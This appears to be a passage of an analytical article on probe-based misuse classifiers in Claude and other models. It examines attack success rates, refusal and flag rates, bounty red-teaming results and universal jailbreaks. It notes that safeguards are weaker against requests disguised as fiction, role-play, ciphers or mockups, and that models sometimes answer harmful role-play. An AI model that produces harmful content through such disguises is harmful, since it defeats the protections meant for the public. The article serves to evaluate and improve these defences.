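where zₜ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens and the sum covers all positions. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on the highest scores, which discourages false alarms.

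The attack success rate of about 1.4% mentioned earlier comes from a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that the researchers tested before building the full system. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On the same attacks, the probe did better than a very small text classifier and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

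The probe's miss rate could be higher than 1.4%, because attacks that the model refused don't count as successes. If only 1,400 of the test's 7,000 exchanges contained harmful answers, for example, 98 successful attacks would be 1.4% of all exchanges but 7% of the harmful ones. The researchers also don't separate the results by disguise, so a strong average could hide a weakness to stories or ciphers.

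Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on small open models give some reason to doubt this, though their attacker had much more access to the model than a Claude user does.

### Two abstracts for two systems

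The paper's abstracts give different figures because they describe different systems. The abstract on the conference website reports a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold saving in computation. Those figures belong to a cascade of two text classifiers with no probe. The abstract in the conference proceedings, like the one in the full paper, reports 0.05% and a 40-fold saving, which belong to the production system with the probe. Both savings are relative to the single exchange classifier. These are the four systems in the paper:

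| System | Probe? | Computation, relative to the earlier safeguard | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier safeguard | No | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | No | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | No | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system | Yes | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

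The computation figures confirm the match, because 150 divided by 27.8 is about 5.4 and 150 divided by 3.5 is about 43. With the probe, the safeguard needed much less computation, but the system that uses it refused slightly more queries than the cascade without it.

Anthropic also says in its summary that refusals fell by 87% compared with the original classifiers. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original system in an earlier paper. Measured against the 0.073% for the version in the table, the fall is about 32%.

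Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for successful attacks on its production system. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness, defined as a single strategy that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No strategy worked on all eight questions. These results are good evidence that the system is hard to attack.

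The red-teaming result is weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust, because the counts are so small. If the production system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, red-teamers would find an average of about 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They would find one or none about 48% of the time, assuming that attempts are independent. Even at the earlier safeguard's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

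The absence of a universal jailbreak should also be interpreted with some caution, because nobody in the bounty program found one for the cascade without a probe either. Experts outside the program did find one for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper reports no such attack on the production system, which could mean that the system is stronger or that experts have spent less time on it.

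### Flag rates when harm is rare

Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate by running the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. That rate is equal to 500 flags per million exchanges. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges per million, to the text classifier, so about one in 110 of those was flagged.

The 500 flags don't reveal how many disguised requests got through. Here are three invented cases, each with a million exchanges:

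| Harmful requests | Caught | Missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Total flags | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 410 | 500 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 490 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 400 | 500 | 90% |

The flag rate is 0.05% in every case, so false alarms can't exceed 500 per million queries. That limit is useful to a developer worried about annoying its users. Anthropic's summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Most flags are probably false alarms if requests about weapons are very rare, but the flag rate alone doesn't establish that.

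Checking unflagged exchanges would help, but it is slow because harmful requests are rare. A reviewer who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges would expect to find about 0.1 missed requests in the first case, 0.9 in the second and 9 in the third. A language model could read far more, but it might miss the same disguises that got past the safeguard. Red-teaming avoids the problem of rarity because every attempt is meant to be harmful. It can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't measure how many harmful requests are missed in real traffic, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what users send.

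A flag rate also depends on what the developer has decided to block. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's release, thezvi notes that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of one benchmark with the new model, down from 42%. Anthropic had begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of the drop may reflect the new policy rather than better detection.

### Probes in recent system cards

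Developers have extended probes from weapons to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was introducing probes to flag cyber misuse as Claude writes its answers. Google has also deployed misuse probes in Gemini. OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers to its GPT-5.6 models, where they monitor sensitive domains and can intervene.

OpenAI's published results don't isolate the effect of these classifiers. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This could mean fewer misses, more false alarms or both, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 safeguards improved coverage of universal jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming. It also reports that the newer model Astra refuses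 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the models' own refusals, not the performance of the activation classifiers.

The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and sends suspicious exchanges to a text classifier, as in the weapons system. Three outside companies attacked these safeguards on an early version of the model:

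| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | Completed one harmful task, using prompts specific to it |
| 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | Completed none |
| Grayswan | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task | Completed none |

Trajectory Labs found no new universal jailbreak. These are good results, but they come from fairly short tests of the whole set of safeguards. The card doesn't give separate results for fiction, role-play or encoding.

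Anthropic also used real traffic to check how often the safeguards block different kinds of vulnerability research. It sampled exchanges picked up by its monitoring probes and had a language model grade them. This finds relevant conversations efficiently, but the sample can't include disguised requests that the probes missed. The sample is therefore more useful for studying false alarms than misses.

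In the card's tests across 16 policy areas, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of single harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt. Anthropic's reviewers found that, in several areas, failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role-play. A second safeguard would be most useful in those cases, but Anthropic ran the tests with its production probes switched off, so the results don't show whether the probes would have caught any of the harmful role-play that the model answered.
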